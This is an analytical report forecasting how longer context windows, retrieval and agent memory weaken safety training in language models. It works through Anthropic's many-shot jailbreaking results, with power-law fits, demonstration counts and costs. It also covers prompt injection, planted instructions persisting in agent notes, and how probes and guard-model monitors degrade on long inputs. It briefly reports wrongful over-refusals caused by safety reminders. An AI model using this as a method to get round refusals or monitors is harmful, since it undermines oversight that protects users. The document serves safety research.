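# Forecasting how longer contexts and retrieval will erode training-time safety interventions

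## Safety in the weights, safety at inference, and what context can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples and ratings that teach it, among other things, to decline requests for help with serious harm. It usually does decline, but other text in its input can change that. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a simple case. A model that refuses a harmful request sent alone will probably still refuse it after a handful of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with similar requests. After many more such exchanges (Anthropic tested up to 256), the same model becomes likely to answer, even though only its input has changed.

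### Tokens, weights and activations

Models read and write tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents and the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the text the model trained on. Several of Anthropic's 2026 models have windows of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

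Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer, and they depend on both the weights and the tokens so far. Every user of a deployed model gets the same weights, but the activations differ with the input, so behaviour can differ too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured one such difference in Qwen3, an open family of models with a switch that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In the version with 1.7 billion weights, turning the switch on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% without changing the weights. The reasoning became part of the context even though the model wrote it, not a user.

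A training-time safety intervention is any change a developer makes to a model's weights or training data to make it safer. Inference is the running of a trained model. Inference-time monitoring consists of checks that run while a deployed model is working and can flag, block or redirect what it reads or writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls safeguards "baked into the model parameters" a first line of defence and external monitoring a second.

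### Putting safety into the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers to sample requests, including refusals, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for OpenAI's InstructGPT with about 13,000 prompts and a team of 40 contractors. Developers now use far more examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe of OLMo 3, an open model, which has 2.1 million examples at this stage, including 10,957 from the safety dataset CoCoNot.

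Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model using people's comparisons of answers. In OpenAI's version, labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, while a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point kept it from producing nonsense that scored well. Human approval is only a proxy for good behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues note that models trained this way sometimes pander to the user.

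Direct preference optimization (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Each training item is a request with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Let A be the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and let B be the same quantity for the rejected answer. The loss is −log σ(β(A − B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to its starting point. Training lowers the loss by increasing A − B. For a harmful request, the chosen answer is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says that refusals written by people were improbable text for the model, and that training on them inflated its refusal rate and made it lose other skills. The developers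 instead used refusals that the model had generated itself.

Data filtering removes text before the model can learn from it. A developer worried about biological weapons might remove virology papers. Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering limits broad domains of knowledge better than it limits narrow behaviours. The difficulties they list include cost, filtering errors and the fact that a document can be harmful in one setting but not another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined strong filtering with circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts harmful internal states. The combination improved resistance to attacks that work through the context.

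Unlearning has the same aim as filtering, but the developer fine-tunes a finished model to suppress a particular capability, such as knowledge of biothreats. It is more targeted than filtering, but current methods are often fragile and can damage related abilities. Both methods change what a model knows, whereas fine-tuning and preference training aimed at refusal change how it uses that knowledge. A long input can get around these two kinds of safeguard in different ways.

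Latif and colleagues tested how training changes the way OLMo 3, in its version with 7 billion weights, responds to harmful requests. They sent the model from each training stage requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and had another model judge whether the answers gave substantive help. The base model's answers did so 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.0%, preference optimization raised it again, and the final model was at 3.9%. On a second test set, AILuminate, the rate fell less, from 35.4% for the base model to 9.8% for the final one. The requests were sent without a long context, so these rates provide a baseline but little evidence about what happens at 500,000 tokens.

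### Checks that run beside the model

A guard model is a separate language model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are widely used examples. Running one on every input and output is expensive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind point out that a monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of the service. They turned to monitoring because they think current methods of training models to refuse are not robust enough.

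A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small false positive rate produces many wrong flags.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by a learned set of numbers, averages the results over the whole input and raises a flag if the average passes a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) explain in *Speculative Probing* that the designs using the least computation are limited as a result, because a probe that looks at a single position cannot model how distant parts of a text relate to each other. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalize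 poorly to long ones, so monitors may weaken along with the model's own training as contexts grow.

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute first, then sends some inputs to a check that uses more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Their cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a similar system at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and one version sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. When the first check can only escalate inputs, a higher rate of false alarms is acceptable, because each one uses some extra compute but does not turn a user away.

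### Why useful models are open to this

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from text in its input, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full account of it, for GPT-3. In one task, translation, the input shows a few English words with their French equivalents, then an English word on its own, and the model supplies the French. Each worked example is called a shot, or demonstration. GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens usually had room for between 10 and 100 of them. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples or recognizes a pattern it met in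 training.

This ability accounts for much of a model's usefulness on tasks its developers didn't foresee. A bookkeeper can show it twenty invoices sorted into the firm's own unusual categories, and it will sort the next one sensibly. But the mechanism has no obvious way to distinguish good patterns from bad ones. The model predicts what comes next from everything so far, and a long run of compliance is evidence that more compliance will follow. Its trained tendency to refuse works against this, and the outcome depends on which influence is stronger. Anthropic found that the effects of harmful and harmless demonstrations follow the same kind of curve as the number of demonstrations grows, which suggests that a developer who simply suppressed the ability would also lose much of the model's usefulness.

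The effect of safety training may also be rather shallow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, cite earlier evidence that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. If so, once a context gets the model to start complying, the training does less to stop it from continuing. Training might still teach models to make an exception for harmful patterns. Developers can include long inputs with such patterns in the training data, but how much that helps has to be tested.

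### Four things a context can supply

The word "context" covers at least four different influences, and evidence about one of them often tells us little about the others.

The input may contain demonstrations to imitate, and it is not obvious whether a model learns their particular content, their surface format, or the general task they imply. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) mixes harmless and harmful examples of compliance and tests which kind carries over to a later harmful request. If harmless examples were enough, any long and helpful conversation would weaken refusals, even without an attacker.

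The context may contain information the model can use. Most of it comes through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a document store or the web and adds the results to the model's input before it answers. This information can undo filtering and unlearning, because a model that never saw a virology paper in training can read one in its context window. It does not necessarily make the model more willing to help with harm.

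Instructions in the context can make a model more or less safe. Wang and colleagues added a short reminder to the system prompt of Qwen3-8B that it must not answer questions that break the rules. Its rate of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, rose from 32.5% to 60.25%. However, its wrongful refusals of sensitive but harmless questions also rose, from about 5% to about 13% on average across five test sets. With retrieval, instructions can also come from strangers who plant them in a web page or document, an attack known as prompt injection. According to developers' own figures, collected by Bengio and colleagues, the attack's success rate has been falling over time but is still relatively high.

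Finally, length alone can change a model's behavior, whatever the text contains. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, with padding added to their inputs. Refusal rates changed unpredictably with the amount, type and position of the padding, and for some models they rose sharply. The paper offers one possible explanation, that training concentrates on short sequences, which would make long tasks unfamiliar. Longer inputs also reduce accuracy. A model's effective context length, the longest input at which it still reaches a stated accuracy, is often far shorter than its context window.

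Real inputs mix these influences. A prompt with 256 demonstrations is also a long prompt, and a search result may contain both a fact and an instruction. To separate the effect of demonstrations from the effect of length, an experiment needs a control with the same number of tokens of neutral text.

### The forecasting question

As inputs lengthen and retrieval systems grow, how much more likely will safety-trained models be to comply with harmful requests than when the same requests arrive alone? And how much of the work of stopping harmful attempts will then fall to monitors?

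Among harmful attempts that either the model's trained behaviour or a monitor stops, the safety burden share is the fraction that only monitors stop. If a model refuses 90 of 100 attempts and monitors catch 5 of the other 10, the share is 5 in 95. An attempt that the model would have refused is credited to the model even if a monitor also flags it. The share can rise because refusals weaken or because monitors improve. It also leaves out the 5 attempts that got through, so it means little without that number.

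In the first half, erosion means that the same weights produce more harmful behaviour in response to the same request as the context grows. A general loss of accuracy does not count. Anthropic calls the decline in accuracy and recall as tokens accumulate "context rot", and it may cause a model to lose track of a harmful request just as it would a harmless one. Refusal rates alone are a poor measure of erosion. *When Refusals Fail* raises the possibility that something other than safety training triggers some of the extra refusals under padding, and a drop in refusals may come with answers too muddled to help anyone. A better test counts the harmful help a model gives and compares it with the model's performance on harmless tasks at the same length. Erosion has occurred if harmful help becomes more common while performance on harmless tasks stays good. It has also occurred if a retrieved document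 restores knowledge that filtering removed and the model then gives harmful help it could not give before, even if its tendency to comply has not changed.

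## How fast context windows and retrieval have grown

Context can erode a model's training only through text that reaches the model, so a forecast has to start with how much text that is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has the most useful public data on context windows. It collected the window sizes and release dates of 123 models from May 2023 to June 2025, then fitted a line to the logarithm of window length against release date for models whose windows were among the ten longest at release. The slope implies that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 10- to 50-fold.

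The estimate of 30 times a year may be somewhat high for the very longest windows. The data start with so few models that the first eleven all count as frontier models, including two with windows of only 4,000 tokens, which pull down the early end of the trend line. The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. From PaLM 2-M, with 8,000 tokens in May 2023, to Llama 4 Scout, with 10 million in April 2025, windows grew about 44 times a year. Starting two months later, from Claude 2 with its 100,000 tokens, the rate is about 14 times a year.

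### How much of the window a model can use

Epoch AI measured effective context length with two benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench tests comprehension of long stories. MRCR tests whether a model can find one passage in a long conversation that also contains similar passages, and Epoch AI used the easiest setting, with a single distractor. For each model and benchmark, it fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length, then found the length at which accuracy would be 80%. A model's score is the average of its two lengths. When a model had a result on only one benchmark, Epoch AI estimated the other from the fairly loose correlation between them.

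| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-M | May 2023 | 8,000 | no data | |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | no data | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 (September 2024 version) | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
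| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

Up to the spring of 2025, the size of a model's context window was a very poor guide to how much text the model could use. Llama 4 Scout had the largest window in the data, but its accuracy fell to 80% after about a page of text. OpenAI's o3 could use most of its window, which was one fiftieth the size of Scout's.

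Epoch AI estimates that the effective context length of top models grew more than 250-fold in nine months. This figure seems to come from the fitted trend, which is about 3,000-fold a year. Comparing the best model of September 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) with the best of June 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) gives 128-fold growth. Progress is very fast by either estimate, but the measurements are noisy, and the confidence interval on the yearly rate runs from 200 to 20,000. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same version date, 25 March 2025, but their effective lengths differ ninefold (122,505 and 13,643 tokens). The June figure of 876,930 tokens also rests partly on extrapolation, because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. On MRCR's hardest setting, with seven distractors, the same model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

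### The 30-times trend as a forecast

The last model to set a record in these data came out in April 2025, so the trend can be tested over the 20 months to December 2026. Starting from 10 million tokens, growth of 30 times a year would multiply the window by about 290 (30^(20/12)), to about 2.9 billion tokens. Growth of 10 times a year, the low end of the confidence interval, would bring it to about 460 million.

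No model on sale has a context window close to either figure. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* (2026), a table kept by a company that sells context compression, lists a window of about one million tokens for every flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek as of 28 November 2026. Llama 4 Scout still has the largest advertised window, at 10 million tokens, but users have to run the model themselves to get all of it. LM Market Cap's catalogue *Large Context Window AI Models* lists a hosted version with 1.3 million tokens, and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 2 million. On 2 December, Subquadratic, a small company, announced a model with a window of 4 million tokens in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

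The trend failed as a forecast even under more conservative assumptions. Llama 4 Scout is arguably an unfair starting point, since its window was mostly nominal. But growth of only 10 times a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro's one million usable tokens in June 2025 would still give 32 million tokens by December 2026, eight times the window of SubQ Savant and about thirty times that of the flagships.

For the largest developers, the stall began earlier than the record suggests. The programmer Simon Willison noted in March 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 1,048,576 input tokens. Google later doubled that limit, but its autumn 2026 flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, is back to 1,048,576. OpenAI reached 1,047,576 tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

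The number of models with a window of this size did grow. LM Market Cap lists 428 models with windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and 196 of them have at least a million. Anthropic's smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has a million, up from 200,000 in its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Effective length probably kept growing too. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (March 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, a later version of one of Epoch AI's two benchmarks. SubQ Savant scored 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a much easier test. According to Morph, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, though on Epoch AI's measure it fell to 80% before 7,000.

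For safety, the wider availability and better use of million-token windows may matter more than the absence of billion-token ones. A million-token window can already hold far more demonstrations than the 256 Anthropic tested in 2024.

### Why the largest windows stopped growing

Cost is the best-documented reason. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run. In the standard design, called dense attention, a model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the input roughly quadruples this part of the computation. Subquadratic's design chooses which earlier tokens to compare based on their content, and its computation grows only in proportion to the input. The company calculates that dense attention needs 23 times as much computation per layer as its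 own method at 128,000 tokens, and 575 times as much at 4 million.

Memory also limits context length. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read to avoid recomputing them for each new word of the answer. Willison reports that, for two open Qwen models Alibaba released in January 2025, processing a million tokens took at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory with 7 billion weights and at least 320 gigabytes with 14 billion. At two bytes each, the smaller model's weights fill only 14 gigabytes, so most of the memory went to handling the context.

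Customers also have ways to manage without a larger window. The most common in long agent runs is compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of the history with a summary when the window fills up. Compaction loses detail, and developers would like less of it. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI raised the default context of GPT-6.1 Sol in its agent products from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens in October 2026 so that compaction would happen less often. The model's maximum is a million tokens. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called 500,000 the best balance of experience and performance for most users, which suggests that the maximum was not what limited them.

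Another reason to stay below the limit is that output quality falls as inputs grow. Morph cites tests by the company Chroma in which all 18 models became less accurate with longer inputs. Morph has a commercial interest in this finding, but users had already complained of the same problem. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens and stopped following its system prompt. This is an anecdote about models that are now old, but it has some relevance here because developers often put safety instructions in the system prompt.

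None of these obstacles looks permanent. SubQ Savant takes 45 seconds to begin answering a 4-million-token input, and if larger developers adopt similar designs, context windows could start growing quickly again. A forecast for the next year or two should probably centre on windows of one to four million tokens, with some weight on a jump to tens of millions.

### What long inputs cost

Price strongly affects how much of a context window people fill. Until 2026, the leading developers mostly charged double for input once a request passed a certain length. That year, Anthropic and Google dropped the surcharge on their newest models, while OpenAI kept it.

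| Model | Price as of | Input, per million tokens | Long input, per million tokens | Threshold (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | $3.50 | $7.00 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | $3.00 | $6.00 | 200,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | $3.00 | $3.00 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 200,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $16.00 | 272,000 |
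| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | $4.00 | $4.00 | none |

On 13 March 2026, Anthropic cut the price of long inputs, so a request of 900,000 tokens now costs the same per token as one of 9,000. Google charges a single rate for Gemini 4 Argon at any length (Puter, *Gemini API Pricing*, 2026), but Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, reports that this rate rose from $2 to $4 on 1 December. Long inputs therefore cost the same as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and short ones cost twice as much.

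OpenAI applies its long-context surcharge to the whole request, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.18, and one more token raises the cost to $4.35. Morph's table omits the surcharge and so understates the cost of filling OpenAI's windows by half. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI waived the surcharge for subscribers when it raised the default to 500,000 tokens, so they have no price incentive to keep their inputs short.

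Repeated input has become much cheaper than new input, which benefits agents most because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. Morph estimates that by the fiftieth tool call, the history alone can exceed 150,000 tokens, all billed again each time. With caching, the model's developer stores the processed history and charges less for reading it back. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens for new input to Claude Fable 5.1 and $0.25 for cached input. For an agent that takes 100 steps with a steady 500,000 tokens of history, the history would cost about $500 without caching and about $19 with it, including the charge for storing it the first time.

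These prices limit ordinary use more than they limit attacks. A company that sends millions of requests will notice if the rate doubles, but someone trying to break a model's safety training may need only a few long inputs. At OpenAI's long-context rate for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, 900,000 tokens cost 18 cents.

### Text from outside the window

A model connected to a search engine can reach far more text than it can read at once. Retrieval changes what text can enter the context window without making the window larger. Window size and the collection being searched therefore affect different kinds of erosion of safety training. The number of demonstrations that can influence a model together depends on the window size, while the chance that the model will find a particular virology paper depends on the collection it can search.

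Retrieval datastores have long been larger than context windows. In 2024, *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, introduced an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 1.4 million times. It reported that models kept improving on language modelling and several other tasks as the datastore grew, with no obvious levelling off. On knowledge-intensive questions, a smaller model with a large datastore could beat a larger model without one. The model still saw only a few retrieved passages at a time.

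Google's commercial document assistant, NotebookLM, can also handle more text than fits in its context window. Steven Johnson, who helped create it, said in November 2024 (quoted by Willison) that the window had grown from about 1,500 words when work began in the summer of 2022 to up to 1.5 million. He said "various other tricks" let the system effectively handle 25 million words, which is about 17 times what fitted in the window.

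There seems to be no public data series on the size of retrieval stores comparable to Epoch AI's on context windows, so any growth rate for them would be a guess. Large stores are cheap, though. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day to store searchable files, with the first gigabyte free, and $2.50 per thousand searches. A gigabyte of plain English text is around 250 million tokens, at four characters per token. The search index takes up some of the space, so a paid gigabyte holds less text than that, but probably still many times what fits in a context window.

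With web search, a model draws on whatever the search engine has indexed, which neither the developer nor the customer controls. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches and bills the returned text at the model's normal rate. Google gives customers 5,000 free searches a month across its Gemini 3 models, then charges $14 per thousand. At about a cent each, searches are cheap enough for an agent to make dozens in one task, and every result takes up room in the context window alongside the original request.

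Agent memory adds a third quantity, the total amount a model reads over a long job. Epoch AI estimated how much computer work would fit in a context window if the agent recorded it as screenshots, at two frames a second and 250 tokens a frame. A million tokens would hold about half an hour of work, 10 million nearly six hours, and 10 billion around eight months. Text is far more compact: Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks roughly 100,000 tokens a day at work, so a million-token window would hold about ten days' worth.

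Context windows are still too small to hold months of work, so developers have turned to notes. CometAPI's *what is gpt 6 astra* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows, which helps it stay consistent through long programming jobs. An agent that fills a 500,000-token window ten times, compacting or taking notes in between, reads several million tokens but never has more than 500,000 in context at once. By the end, most of what it read is gone, including most of the demonstrations or padding that might have weakened its refusals. But the agent chose what to write down while the earlier text was still in context. If that text included a planted instruction, the notes may carry it into every later window, even after the original page is gone.

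## The 2024 many-shot experiments and their power law

The fullest measurements of how demonstrations weaken refusals predate the spread of million-token windows. Anthropic released its many-shot results in April 2024 and presented the full paper, with Cem Anil as first author, at NeurIPS later that year. The experiments covered Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They excluded Google's models because those did not provide the probabilities the analysis needed. All five models are now old, and the attack's success rates on them are a poor guide to how it would perform on current models. The shape of the curve and how training affected it are more useful for a forecast.

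### Behaviour at 5 and at 256 demonstrations

Anthropic tested three kinds of behaviour. The first was complying with malicious requests for help with violence or hatred, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second was giving answers that indicate traits such as psychopathy and narcissism to yes-or-no personality questions. The third was insulting the user, tested with 568 harmless questions and demonstrations in which the assistant answered with insults. Insults require no dangerous knowledge, so this test isolates the model's tendency to imitate the demonstrations.

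For the malicious requests, a classifier built on Claude 2.0 decided whether each answer was a refusal. It agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
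| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anthropic summarises the attack as having no effect with 5 demonstrations and working consistently with 256. "Consistently" seems a bit generous for malicious requests, since more than a quarter of attempts in every category still failed at 205 demonstrations. The attack was more effective for other behaviours. The rate of insults passed 50% at around 8 demonstrations and 90% at 256, and about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the psychopathic answers. The longest prompts for malicious requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful answers was still rising at that length.

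Other members of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The most successful of the other attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on the model reached 2%.

### The power law

Success rates are uninformative near zero. A model that complies once in a thousand attempts and one that complies once in a million will both score 0% on a few hundred questions. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, and found that it followed a simple formula:

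−E[log P(harmful response | n demonstrations)] = C n^(−α) + K

On the left, P is the probability of the harmful answer after n demonstrations. The minus sign makes its logarithm a positive score, and E is the average over many questions. A lower score means the harmful answer is more likely, and a score of zero would mean it is certain.

On the right-hand side, C is the starting resistance, measured as the curve's height above its floor, K, at one demonstration. Anthropic calls C the intercept. The exponent α sets how quickly further demonstrations reduce that resistance. If α is 0.5, each doubling of n multiplies the first term by about 0.71. K is the score that would remain after unlimited demonstrations. When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot.

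The exponents vary widely between behaviours. For malicious requests, the scale of Anthropic's plot runs from about 400 to 560 between 1 and 64 demonstrations, so if K is zero, α can hardly exceed 0.1. For the personality questions, the scale covers about four powers of ten, which suggests exponents above 1.

Part of that gap arises because the score adds up over every token of the answer. A long answer has a low probability even under a model that is willing to help, because it can be worded in so many ways. Claude 2.0 complied with more than a third of deceptive requests at 64 demonstrations, when the scores were still in the hundreds. A threshold on this score therefore does not translate directly into a compliance rate for long answers.

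The power law probably comes from in-context learning generally, since harmless demonstrations follow the same kind of curve. Anthropic analyzed a toy model of in-context learning in which one component averages information from all the demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations, n, grows, the average stabilizes and the probability of success approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The toy model helps explain the general shape of the curve, but not an exponent of 0.1.

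In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside two small models. They tracked the activations for a fixed harmful request as they increased the number of harmful demonstrations from 1 to 16. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones, with intermediate counts falling in order between the two. They interpret this drift as a temporary equivalent of fine-tuning the model on the harmful examples. The mathematical argument for that equivalence is only a first-order approximation, but the gradual drift fits a smooth curve better than a sudden break.

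Other formulas also fit. Anthropic got a closer match on some tasks with C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is an extra constant. This version also gives a finite score at zero demonstrations. Later Bayesian models start from different assumptions and produce other curves.

### The number of demonstrations needed

Suppose a harmful answer becomes likely enough to worry about when the score falls to some threshold L. The number of demonstrations that gets there, n*, follows from the law in three steps:

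C n^(−α) + K = L

n^(−α) = (L − K)/C

n* = (C/(L − K))^(1/α)

The last line requires L to be greater than K. If the floor is at or above the threshold, no finite number of demonstrations is enough.

For example, if K = 0, α = 0.5, C = 20 and L = 1 (a probability of about 37%), then n* is 20², or 400 demonstrations. Training that doubles C to 40 raises n* to 1,600, while training that halves α to 0.25 and leaves C at 20 raises it to 20⁴, or 160,000.

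Each demonstration took roughly 340 tokens if Anthropic's prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens held 205 demonstrations, or roughly 270 if they held 256. At those lengths, a window of one million tokens would fit between 2,900 and 3,700 demonstrations, and more if the answers were shorter. That is at least eleven times the largest number in these experiments.

The 400 demonstrations in the example take 136,000 tokens at 340 tokens each, and the 1,600 take 544,000, so either set fits in a million-token window. A second doubling of C would raise n* to 6,400 demonstrations, or about 2.2 million tokens, which is too long for the flagship models of late 2026 but fits in SubQ Savant's context window.

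The curves for malicious requests were much flatter than an exponent of 0.5 would give. With α = 0.1 and K = 0, doubling C multiplies n* by 1,024, and even a 10% increase in C multiplies it by 2.6. The same sensitivity helps attackers, since lowering C by 10% cuts the number of demonstrations required by about 65%.

### Size, variety and format

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from demonstrations. Their power laws had larger exponents, and they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anthropic considered this worrying because larger models could also do more damage.

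It is unclear how far the pattern extends. In an older family of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion weights, a single exponent fitted models of every size on two harmless tasks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Size changed only the floor. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. A forecast that raised α with every new generation of models would be based on one family and a few tasks.

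The variety of the demonstrations also mattered. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations drawn only from discrimination had no effect, but those drawn from every category except deception worked as well as a set that included it. In the other categories, leaving out the target topic made the attack somewhat less effective, but success still rose with the number of demonstrations. The models seem to have picked up a general pattern of compliance when the examples were varied enough. This makes defense harder, because an attacker does not need examples of the specific harm they want help with.

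Changing the surface format of the demonstrations shifted the intercept but left the exponent about the same. Combining the demonstrations with another published attack made harmful answers more likely at every length Anthropic tested. On HarmBench, such combinations raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

### Training raised the intercept and left the exponent alone

The most important result for forecasting is how safety training changed the curve. Anthropic first tested ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely when there were few demonstrations. Neither reduced the exponent, so further demonstrations wore down the model's resistance as fast as before, from a higher starting point.

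The researchers then trained models against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote examples with 1 to 10 demonstrations, covering every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers. Each example ended in a harmless answer. They trained on about a billion tokens and tested with up to 30 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations.

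Both runs raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged, and Anthropic saw no significant change in K. Anthropic also checked whether reinforcement learning had just made the model's probabilities more extreme, which could raise the score without making the model safer. Correcting for this removed only a small part of the increase. In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning had "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

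If that held in general, every improvement of this kind would multiply n* by a fixed factor, and a long enough window would eventually reach the higher n*. Developers would have to keep raising C as windows grew to maintain the same level of protection.

However, the runs behind this finding were short by current standards. At about 340 tokens per demonstration, the supervised examples were at most 3,400 tokens long and the tests about 10,000, or 1% of a million-token window. Training on up to 10 demonstrations did not flatten the curve in tests with up to 30, but the results don't show what training on several hundred would do.

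### Whether training could still be enough

A fixed exponent lets an attacker overcome training only if the floor K is below the threshold and the attacker can keep adding demonstrations, and neither condition is guaranteed.

A high enough K would stop the attack at any length. Anthropic names two routes to an effective defence, raising K and reducing the exponent, but its runs achieved neither. K is also hard to measure from short prompts. Consider two invented curves, 100 n^(−0.1) and 40 n^(−0.3) + 60. They start at the same value and stay within 5% of each other up to 30 demonstrations, so noisy data from that range could easily fit both. At 3,000 demonstrations the first has fallen to 45 and the second only to 64. If the attack succeeds once the curve falls to 50, it succeeds against the first model at 1,024 demonstrations and never succeeds against the second.

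The floor K would give protection only if it reflected a lasting probability of refusal that demonstrations cannot remove. When answers are long, much of K reflects the many ways to word them, which gives no protection. To detect a lasting probability of refusal, an experiment would have to count harmful answers at very long context lengths as well as fit a curve to the score.

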